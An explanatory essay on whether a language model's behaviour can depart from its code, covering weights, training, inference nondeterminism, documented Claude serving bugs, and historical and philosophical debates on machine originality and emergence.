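# Can a language model's behaviour depart from its code? Training, long runs and the meaning of "emergent" capabilities

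## What is written, what is trained and what runs

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. The makers of these models write a fairly short program, feed it an enormous quantity of text, and have an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers until the predictions are good. They don't write down rules of grammar, arithmetic or conversation, or choose the numbers by hand, which raises the question of how far the result can stray from what they put there. Some people suggest that a model trained again and again, or left running for long enough, could come to behave in ways its code does not account for. They add that the abilities appearing at higher levels of language use might amount to partial cognition, meaning some of the capacities that make up thinking,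 or those capacities to a limited degree.

The answer depends largely on what "its code" means. People use the phrase for at least three different things, and telling them apart requires some technical background.

### Tokens, weights and architecture

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note that English tokens mostly match words, while other languages break into smaller pieces. In their example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. The software replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and from then on the model does arithmetic.

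A neural network does that arithmetic. It consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which determine what the network computes for a given input. (The textbook uses the wider term "parameters" to include a second kind of trained number, called a bias. Here, "weights" covers both.) Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. On a disk, the weights are a large file. In November 2023, the programmer Willison passed on a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a Llama model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight.

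The architecture is the human-written design that specifies how weights and input combine, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are and what each one multiplies by what. It takes surprisingly little code. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023) described the code behind the GPT models as filling just a few screens. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete toy model and its training procedure into a single file of about 200 lines. The model has one layer, 4,192 weights and a context of sixteen characters, and it learns to invent first names from a list of real ones. A course handout that walks students through the program, *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), offers the weights as a separate download, so the code written by a person and the numbers produced by training are in different files.

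### The production loop

Running a model (engineers also say "inference") means using it to produce text, normally with its weights unchanged. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. It splits the context into tokens and passes their embeddings through the network, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a response.

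Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software picks "all", that output becomes part of the model's next input, "So long and thanks for all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

The software chooses each token by a method that is set outside the weights. It can always take the most probable token, so that the same model and context give the same text every time. More often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which are computed after dividing the model's scores by a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the top word from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. So when a chatbot answers the same question in two different ways, the most likely explanation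 is a different draw of random numbers, which requires no change in the model.

An agent, meaning a model that acts through other programs, runs on the same loop. Its text can include commands, such as one to search the web. The surrounding software carries out each command and adds the result to the context, and the loop continues.

### What training changes

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are, and a way to make it smaller. For next-token prediction the number is the loss. Take a passage of text, let the model assign a probability to the correct next token at each of *T* positions, and average the negative logarithms:

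L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(correct next token, given the tokens before it)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, that position adds no penalty. The lower the probability, the larger the penalty, which is why Trott, in *How a model got its weights* (2026), also describes it as surprisal. During training, the model gets the true text so far at each position, regardless of what it predicted earlier, whereas when it runs it continues from its own output.

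Training adjusts the weights to improve a quantity called the training objective, which here means lowering the average loss. The method, gradient descent, calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

A model small enough to work through by hand shows the whole process. Its vocabulary is three tokens, "tick", "tock" and "stop". Its architecture is a table of nine weights, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each possible next token. The model looks up the row for the last token in its context and uses the three weights there as its scores. All nine weights start at zero, although real training normally starts from random numbers. The training text is "tick tock".

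After "tick" the three scores are equal, so each token gets a probability of one third, and the loss is −log(1/3), or 1.099 with natural logarithms. For the gradient, write the loss as the logarithm of the sum of *e* to each score, minus the score of the correct token. Its slope with respect to any one score is then that token's probability, less 1 if the token is the correct one. Take a step of size 1, which means subtracting each slope from its weight:

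| Token after "tick" | Weight before | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tick | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.212 |
| tock | 0 | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0.667 | 0.576 |
| stop | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.212 |

The loss has fallen from 1.099 to 0.551. A second step on the same pair would raise the probability of "tock" to 0.720 and lower the loss to 0.329. The other six weights stay at zero because the prediction did not use them.

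If training stops after the first step and the model runs from the context "tick", it gives "tock" a probability of 0.576. If "tock" is drawn, the context becomes "tick tock". The row for "tock" is still all zeros, so each of the three tokens is equally likely to come next. If "tick" is drawn, the context becomes "tick tock tick", and the model again gives "tock" a probability of 0.576 because it uses the same unchanged row. The table would still be the same after a million tokens. A real model uses far more than the last token, so its probabilities do shift as the context grows, sometimes a great deal, but its weights stay fixed during the run, like the nine in the table.

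Karpathy's file shows the same thing in working code. After the program sets the weights to random starting values, only one line changes them, and that line is inside the training loop. The loop runs 1,000 times, and each time the line adjusts all 4,192 weights, one by one. The code that then generates twenty new names reads the weights but never writes to them. It does store intermediate results for the characters produced so far, but it clears them before starting each new name.

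Large models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. It is learning in a sense, but Jurafsky and Martin state that no weights change in the process and that whatever the model picked up is gone when the conversation ends.

So training a model again and again is different from leaving it running, because more training changes its weights while a longer run changes its context.

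Developers train a model in stages that all update the same weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a model that continues text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected body of text. In its most common form, instruction tuning, this text consists of instructions paired with suitable responses, and the loss counts only the response tokens. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model produce responses, rate them with a reward, and adjust the weights so that high-reward responses become more probable. The reward may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Any later change to a trained model's weights by one of these methods counts as further training.

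### A comparison with ordinary programs

People who study the inner workings of neural networks often use an analogy with software. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares studying a trained network to reverse engineering a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer executes. The first two columns below give the core of that comparison. The third is added here and follows from the production loop.

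| Ordinary program | Neural network | Does it change during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights | No |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture | No |
| Program state, or memory | Activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes from its input) | Yes, with every token |

The comparison is useful for understanding a long run. A word processor that has been open for a month holds a lot in memory and may have become slow or started behaving strangely, but its binary is still the one the user installed.

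A network's weights are like a compiled binary, but they are produced differently. In ordinary software, as Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, people start with goals, write human-readable source code, and compile it into a binary. With a network, they start with a training objective and go straight to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Olah describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as recovering something like source code afterwards. He expects this to be very hard but not impossible, and guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

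A compiler preserves the meaning of source code. If the source adds 5, the binary adds 5, and when the program misbehaves, somebody can usually find the line responsible. Gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights to lower a number, with no source code to preserve. Any weights that lower the number will do, including ones that work in ways nobody had in mind. "It was never programmed to do that" is therefore true of nearly everything a language model does, including its ordinary competence in French.

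### Three things "the code" can mean

Suppose first that the code is the software people wrote: the architecture, the training procedure and the production loop. This software executes as written, so in that sense the model never departs from it, but it determines very little of the model's behaviour. A reader commenting on Karpathy's file reports using the same architecture, with a different vocabulary, to produce little stories in emoji. Even the software and the training data together do not fully determine behaviour. Trott describes a 2025 study in which Fehlauer and colleagues compared models that had the same architecture and the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. The models' predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again, though less so in the smaller models. If "behaviour its code does not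 account for" means behaviour that can't be worked out from the written software alone, every language model shows it from the start, without a long run or repeated training.

The answer is very different if the code is the trained weights. Given the context, the weights fix the probabilities of the next token, and the software samples a token from them. As Scientific American put it in 2023, what the model does with the words before it is "prescribed by its fixed internal connections". Behaviour could depart from the weights only if the software failed to execute them faithfully, which would be a fault in the equipment. A model can still surprise its makers while doing exactly what its weights determine, because nobody can inspect 405 billion numbers and foresee what they will produce in a context no one has tried. Further training replaces the weights, and the behaviour then follows the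 new ones.

The third candidate is the intention behind the system, or the objective meant to capture it. Behaviour can depart from this intention and often does. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a simple case from an early GPT model, in which the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model returned "The small dog crossed the road." This is a reasonable continuation of the text, which is what pretraining had rewarded, but it isn't what the user wanted. Instruction tuning narrowed this gap by changing the objective, though a new objective can also fail to capture the intention. One item in a public set of human preferences asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the answer marked as better contains the false claim that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. Training on that item makes a false statement more probable even when all the software works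 correctly. Because the objective is used only during training, this kind of gap can be fully present on the first day of use.

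## The view that a model only executes what was put into it

Many people would reject the idea that a language model's behaviour can depart from its code. They would argue that a computer carries out instructions and a language model is a program running on a computer, so nothing can come out of it that somebody didn't put in. This argument is about a century older than the electronic computer. It is mostly right, but it supports less than the people who use it tend to think.

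### Lovelace, Samuel and the parrots

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last of them, Note G (reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology), she warned against "exaggerated ideas" about the machine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate one.

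Her position was less absolute than the famous lines suggest. She warned in the same passage that people who overrate a novelty tend to underrate it afterwards. In the note before, she accepted that someone might invent arbitrary laws for a series, set the Engine to work on them and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she doubted that this would be much more than a "philosophical amusement".

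Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, stated this view bluntly in *Science* in September 1960. He was replying to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which had warned in the same journal that learning machines could slip out of their makers' control. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. One of his main examples was a checkers program that Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* gives a fuller wording, with "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle of the sentence. Samuel argued that any intentions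 a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel never softened his position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

The best-known modern relative of this view dates from 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". (Stochastic means random.) Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew in 2021 that people who see well-formed English apply meaning to it, and so are fooled into thinking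 the computer has said something when it has only reproduced patterns. She later added a second label, "synthetic text extruding machine". She also disowns a popular misquotation, "AI is a stochastic parrot". Her phrase described large language models that people use to synthesize text, not AI in general.

Bender and her colleagues claim more than Lovelace did. They hold that a model recombines pieces of its training text and that it has no access to meaning. Either claim could be false of a machine that executes its program perfectly. A pocket calculator, for instance, is entirely determined by its design, but it doesn't answer sums by stitching together sums it has seen. Their view therefore needs evidence about what training builds inside a network and about what understanding requires, which the simpler argument that a machine can't depart from its program does not need.

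### The argument from determination

At full strength the simpler argument has four premises:

1. Given a context, the weights and the architecture fix a score for every possible next token.
2. A selection rule, with a random draw if the rule uses one, picks one token from those scores.
3. Software and hardware carry out these steps, and the state they are in fixes the arithmetic they actually perform.
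4. The next context is the old one plus the chosen token, plus anything that arrives from outside, such as a user's message or a search result.

In symbols, with the architecture and the selection rule inside the function F:

yₜ = F(W, cₜ, rₜ, eₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ followed by yₜ and xₜ

The weights, the first context, the first random draw and the initial state of the executing system determine the first token. That token and any outside input determine the second context, which helps determine the second token, and the process repeats for as long as the model runs. Even after a million tokens, these factors completely explain every token, leaving nothing else that could cause a departure.

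A model that chooses its output at random is still executing its code. The random draws normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. Even a physically random source would only choose among tokens with probabilities set by the weights and the temperature. More training doesn't make behaviour depart from the code either, because training is also a computation. The new weights follow from the old weights, the data, the objective, the training program and its random draws.

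This argument is strong. To refute it, someone would have to record the weights, the context, the random draws and the state of the machine, work out from them which token must come next, and then see the model produce a different one with no fault in the equipment. Believers in strong emergence hold that a whole can have properties that don't follow from its parts even in principle. To claim that such a property could change even one token, they would have to say which premise of the argument is false.

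### Determined by the program, foreseen by the programmer

The argument doesn't show that a machine can't produce anything new, surprise its makers or get out of hand, though people usually want it to. Turing (1950) named the argument "Lady Lovelace's objection" and rebutted these stronger versions in the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test.

Turing answered the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise by saying that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had done his calculations in a hurry. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine. More seriously, he argued that the objection assumes that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Working out consequences takes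 effort, and the result can surprise the person who supplied the premises.

Lovelace's main example supports him. In Note G she explained how the Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many areas of mathematics. She said the same 25 operation cards would be enough to compute every number from the third in her series onward, however far the calculation went. Someone using those cards could therefore know exactly how to order the Engine to compute the hundredth Bernoulli number without knowing what that number is.

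Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, so trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Yet the program determined every reply, and anyone who had it could find a given reply by running it.

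A program determines an output if the output follows from the program and its inputs. A programmer foresees an output if she knows it before the run, which depends on how much calculating she has done and how much she could do in a lifetime. Determination doesn't give foresight, and with 405 billion weights the distance between the two is enormous. (Philosophers call a property weakly emergent when it follows from the parts and their rules but people can in practice find it only by running the system.)

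Wiener objected that people may understand a machine's behaviour too late. He conceded that it may be true in principle that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but this might happen long after the machine has finished, or even many generations later. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The program could run without error, yet the owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

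Wiener's checkers example shows how a machine can outplay its programmer while still following its program. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed number, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, calculates which multipliers would have fitted the won games better than the lost and drawn ones, and continues with those. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, with tactics that could be "quite unforeseen". They were still weak in the endgame because they used the same strategy at every stage.

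Samuel could accept all of this. He had specified the factors and the rule for revising the multipliers, so the winning tactics followed from what he put in. But Wiener was objecting to the inference from "nothing comes out which has not been put in" to the comfortable belief that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. Samuel defended the premise but gave no reason to accept the inference. Wiener had the stronger argument on this point, whether or not his wider alarm about automation was justified.

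Samuel also argued that anyone who believes a machine does more than its instructions must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Many scientists and philosophers would accept the second option, or at least that human actions have mechanical causes. For them, if a complete causal history rules out originality, people don't originate anything either. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that his own "original work" had not simply grown from a seed that teaching planted in him. To separate people from machines, Samuel needed a further premise about the human will, because showing that a machine's behaviour is determined isn't enough.

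### What "put in" means when nobody chose the weights

Samuel put in the factors his program could consider, but nobody puts anything so specific into a language model. Even in the earlier three-token model, nobody typed in the final weight connecting "tick" to "tock". For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, "put in" can mean at least three things.

If "put into it" means that somebody knew how to order the behaviour, which was Lovelace's standard, then most of what a language model does was not put into it. For example, no engineer knows how to write down the weights that let a model translate French.

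They might instead mean that the training data contained it. This is closer to Bender's view, and it's often a fair description. A model can answer that Paris is the capital of France because that fact appeared many thousands of times in its training text. But a model's behaviour also depends on its random starting weights, as Fehlauer and colleagues found, and nobody chose those weights for their later effects.

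In the widest sense, "put in" covers everything that causally contributed to the model's behaviour: the program, the data, the objective, the random numbers and the conversation. Samuel's sentence is then true of every language model, malfunctions aside, and the argument from determination proves it. But in this sense the sentence is no reassurance that the behaviour is under control, because earlier weather also causes a storm that nobody controls.

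Turing anticipated most of this when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate with the machine, the information conveyed can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives a model 10,000 pass-or-fail rewards in modern reinforcement learning conveys at most 10,000 bits through them, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, while the training procedure may adjust billions of weights. The rewards therefore can't have specified each adjustment. Turing expected the teacher to remain "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In light of that, he thought the claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order "appears strange".

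He also addressed a puzzle about learning machines. If a machine's rules fully describe how it behaves whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules, which apply temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the training program corresponds to the constitution and the weights to the ordinary laws passed under it.

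### Malfunction as the literal exception

Turing treated the exception Samuel made in passing more carefully, by distinguishing two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An "error of conclusion" arises only once people attach meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false sentence, and a machine in perfect working order can make one. When a chatbot invents a court case, its weights and software are working exactly as they do when the answer is right, so the mistake is an error of conclusion.

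Turing observed that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning and discuss abstract machines, which can't have any. Language models run on real computers, which round numbers and rely on compilers that have bugs. If a model ever does something that its weights and written software literally don't account for, these are the places to look for the cause. Engineers have recently documented such cases in detail, along with some that only look similar.

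### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software takes the highest-scoring token every time. With exact arithmetic, the same weights and the same context would therefore always give the same text, but on real servers they often don't.

The clearest demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He and published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

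The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. It then stores 10.04 as 10.0, and the order in which it adds things up begins to matter. Say a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four small contributions of 0.04, and a rival token has a score of 10.1:

| Order of addition | What happens | Final score | Winner at temperature zero |
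|---|---|---|---|
| Start from 10.0 and add each 0.04 in turn | Each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0 | 10.0 | The rival, at 10.1 |
| Add the four small numbers first | They make 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2 | 10.2 | This token |

Real hardware does most of its sums with more precision than this, but a language model performs a vast number of additions for each token. In the lab's demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

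The usual operations for producing a token add their numbers in a fixed order, provided the inputs have the same shape. Engineers often attribute variation in the order to the many cores of a graphics processor working at once, since the total would change from run to run if it depended on which core finished first. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't what happens when a language model runs. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result every time.

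The shape changes with the number of users' requests that a server handles together, in a batch, to save time. When a batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum across several cores and then adds up the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Other users' requests affect only how the additions are grouped, and no text passes from one request to another.

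The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that have almost the same score. The chosen token then becomes part of the context, so the two runs continue different texts and drift further apart. The effect is irregular. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model received one prompt at temperature zero in five batch settings. A batch of eight identical prompts departed from the single run at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 matched it exactly.

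Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since no random draw is involved. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, and that numerical differences need a separate remedy. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were then identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version and 26 with the standard software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

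In the notation of the argument from determination, the weights and the context stayed the same and e changed. The argument still holds, but only because it counts the executing system among the causes. The weights and the prompt alone do not fix the output at temperature zero.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) warns that the effect is large enough to invalidate benchmark comparisons that ignore it. The effect can also damage training. In reinforcement learning, the software that generates a model's answers may round differently from the software that updates its weights, so the update treats the answers as coming from a very slightly different model. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers did not correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two calculations matched exactly.

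Some researchers view variability more favourably. The full title of *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls "distributional variability" the heartbeat of artificial cognition. There may be good reasons to study the whole range of answers a model can give, but that range comes from probabilities the model computes from its weights. Rounding on a busy server adds only a little noise to it.

### A compiler fault in Claude

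In August 2025 a compiler changed the meaning of the code it was translating, and for some users the error removed the most probable token from a Claude model's choices (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, September 2025).

When Claude picks a token, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. A large model running on Google's TPUs is spread over many chips, so finding the most probable tokens requires coordinating a sort across all of them. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and its engineers added a workaround. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest, which could cause the top token to be dropped.

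In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26), they deployed a proper fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. This fault was in how the XLA compiler handled approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly but accepts some inaccuracy among the least probable. With the bug, approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The failure could also depend on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

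In Jurafsky and Martin's "So long and thanks for" example, removing the top token, "all", and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.59. Although the weights still give "all" the highest probability, the user would probably see "the".

Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change on September 4, nine or ten days after it began. User reports about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so the company rolled back the change on that model on September 12. It couldn't reproduce the problem on Claude Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens.

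A separate bug in the same weeks produced much stranger output. A misconfiguration on August 25 sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so a few people who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The cause was a speed optimization, though a user who saw an unexpected Thai greeting might well have wondered whether the model was acting on its own.

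These are literal departures, because the machine did something other than what the model's weights and the sampling code specified. But "the code" has several layers, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the compiler departed from its own program. Its programmers had written a mistake into it, and the computer executed that mistake. Only a physical fault, such as a failing chip, would depart from every layer at once.

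### Changes in the surrounding product

In spring 2026 users again reported that Claude had got worse, this time mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. It said that the API, which developers use to access the models directly, and the layer that runs the models were unaffected.

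| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons before answering | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| A standing instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code; a 3% drop on one test for both Opus models |

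The deleted reasoning is the case that most resembles a model going strange after being left on. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so at each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model then appeared forgetful and began to repeat itself. Its weights had not changed, but it was responding to a context that lacked its earlier reasoning.

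Here the product gave the model a different input or setting, which changed its behaviour without any departure from the weights. Users couldn't have told this apart from the compiler fault by looking at the answers, and the engineers had trouble too. In both cases the reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's own tests initially missed the problem. An impression that a model has changed is therefore weak evidence that its weights have changed, and weaker evidence that its behaviour has departed from them.

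None of these faults gave a model an ability it lacked, and it's hard to see how one could. To prove a theorem or debug a program, a model has to get a long series of tokens right, in ways that depend on the problem. A rounding difference picks between tokens that the weights already scored almost equally, regardless of which is correct. The compiler fault removed the model's best guess. Such errors will occasionally produce a better token, but only by chance, so the improvement won't carry over to the next problem. Anyone looking for surprising abilities in a language model has to look at what its weights compute when everything is working.

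## The view that new abilities arise at higher levels of organisation

Some people accept that a language model's weights and software determine everything it does, but still hold that new abilities appear in it, which they call emergence. Market prices emerge from many separate trades, and the behaviour of an ant colony emerges from ants that have no plan for the colony. In the same way, they say, a large network can translate French or write a program although none of its units can do either.

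The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado depends on the air and dust that compose it, yet people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the dependence, but they disagree about how much autonomy a whole can have. A model's behaviour could depart from its code only if the model had a very strong kind of autonomy.

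### Definitions from Mill to Chalmers

John Stuart Mill started the modern debate in *A System of Logic* (1843). He called a law homopathic if causes acting together produce the sum of their separate effects, as when two forces push the same object, and heteropathic if they produce something else. He thought living things follow heteropathic laws, which add to the basic laws of physics without replacing them. G. H. Lewes first used the word "emergence" for this position in 1875.

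C. D. Broad developed this view most fully in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He held that the characteristic properties of a whole made of parts A, B and C in some arrangement are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. Broad still thought the parts and their arrangement completely determined these properties, so every whole built the same way would have them. But he thought the law connecting the parts and their arrangement to the properties was "unique and ultimate", meaning that no deeper law explained it. His view began to lose support soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry made the boundaries between the sciences less distinct.

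An artificial neural network doesn't meet Broad's condition. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, and it works the same way alone as in any network. Someone who had studied a single unit could therefore calculate the output of a network nobody had ever run, for any input, given its weights and wiring.

In physics the idea is associated with Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972). According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Anderson and John Hopfield began the tradition of complexity science, which studies, among other things, how simple, similar parts following local rules produce large-scale structure. Inspired by the essay, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Many AI researchers now use the word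 more narrowly, for sudden jumps in benchmark scores as models grow, but the survey notes that such jumps are neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau wanted a definition of emergence that was useful to scientists and involved nothing mysterious. Suppose a system S consists of small parts, a rule D governs how the parts change from one moment to the next, and P is a large-scale state made up entirely of the states of the parts. Bedau calls P weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters the system later and, if D involves chance, each chance outcome. Simulating the system means applying D repeatedly, feeding in these conditions.

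Bedau imagined a "Laplacian supercalculator" that would be far faster than any person but would still have to go through the steps, because no shorter derivation exists. His point was therefore not about human ignorance.

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), David Chalmers distinguished strong from weak emergence. A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent when truths about it "are unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". He kept the distinction in a book chapter, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). The blog post *Two concepts of emergence* (2020) copies a later wording from his website, which adds to both definitions that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain.

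The two accounts of weak emergence differ slightly. Chalmers's depends on surprise, which can wear off, while Bedau's depends on whether a shortcut exists, regardless of what anyone expects.

### Langton's ant

A very small program shows how a long run can produce something nobody foresaw. In the 1980s Chris Langton described an imaginary ant that lives on an endless grid of squares, each white or black. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) gives its two rules:

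- On a white square, turn 90° right, flip the square's colour and move forward one square.
- On a black square, turn 90° left, flip the square's colour and move forward one square.

Start with every square white and the ant facing north. The first five steps are easy to work out by hand:

| Step | Square | Colour found | New direction | Colour left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | White | East | Black |
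| 2 | East of start | White | South | Black |
| 3 | South-east of start | White | West | Black |
| 4 | South of start | White | North | Black |
| 5 | Start | Black | West | White |

On the fifth step the ant is back on its starting square, but it turns the other way because it changed the colour of that square four steps earlier. The rules stay fixed while the grid changes, much as a language model's weights stay fixed while its own output adds to the context.

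For the first few hundred steps the ant draws simple, often symmetrical shapes. Then the pattern becomes irregular and shows no sign of settling down until roughly step 10,000, when the ant begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle moves it two squares diagonally. It repeats this cycle forever, building a stripe that researchers call the highway.

Neither rule contains an instruction to build a highway. Someone who had watched only the first 9,000 steps could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the ant would wander at random indefinitely. Yet at every step on the highway, the ant still turns right on white and left on black, as it did at the start.

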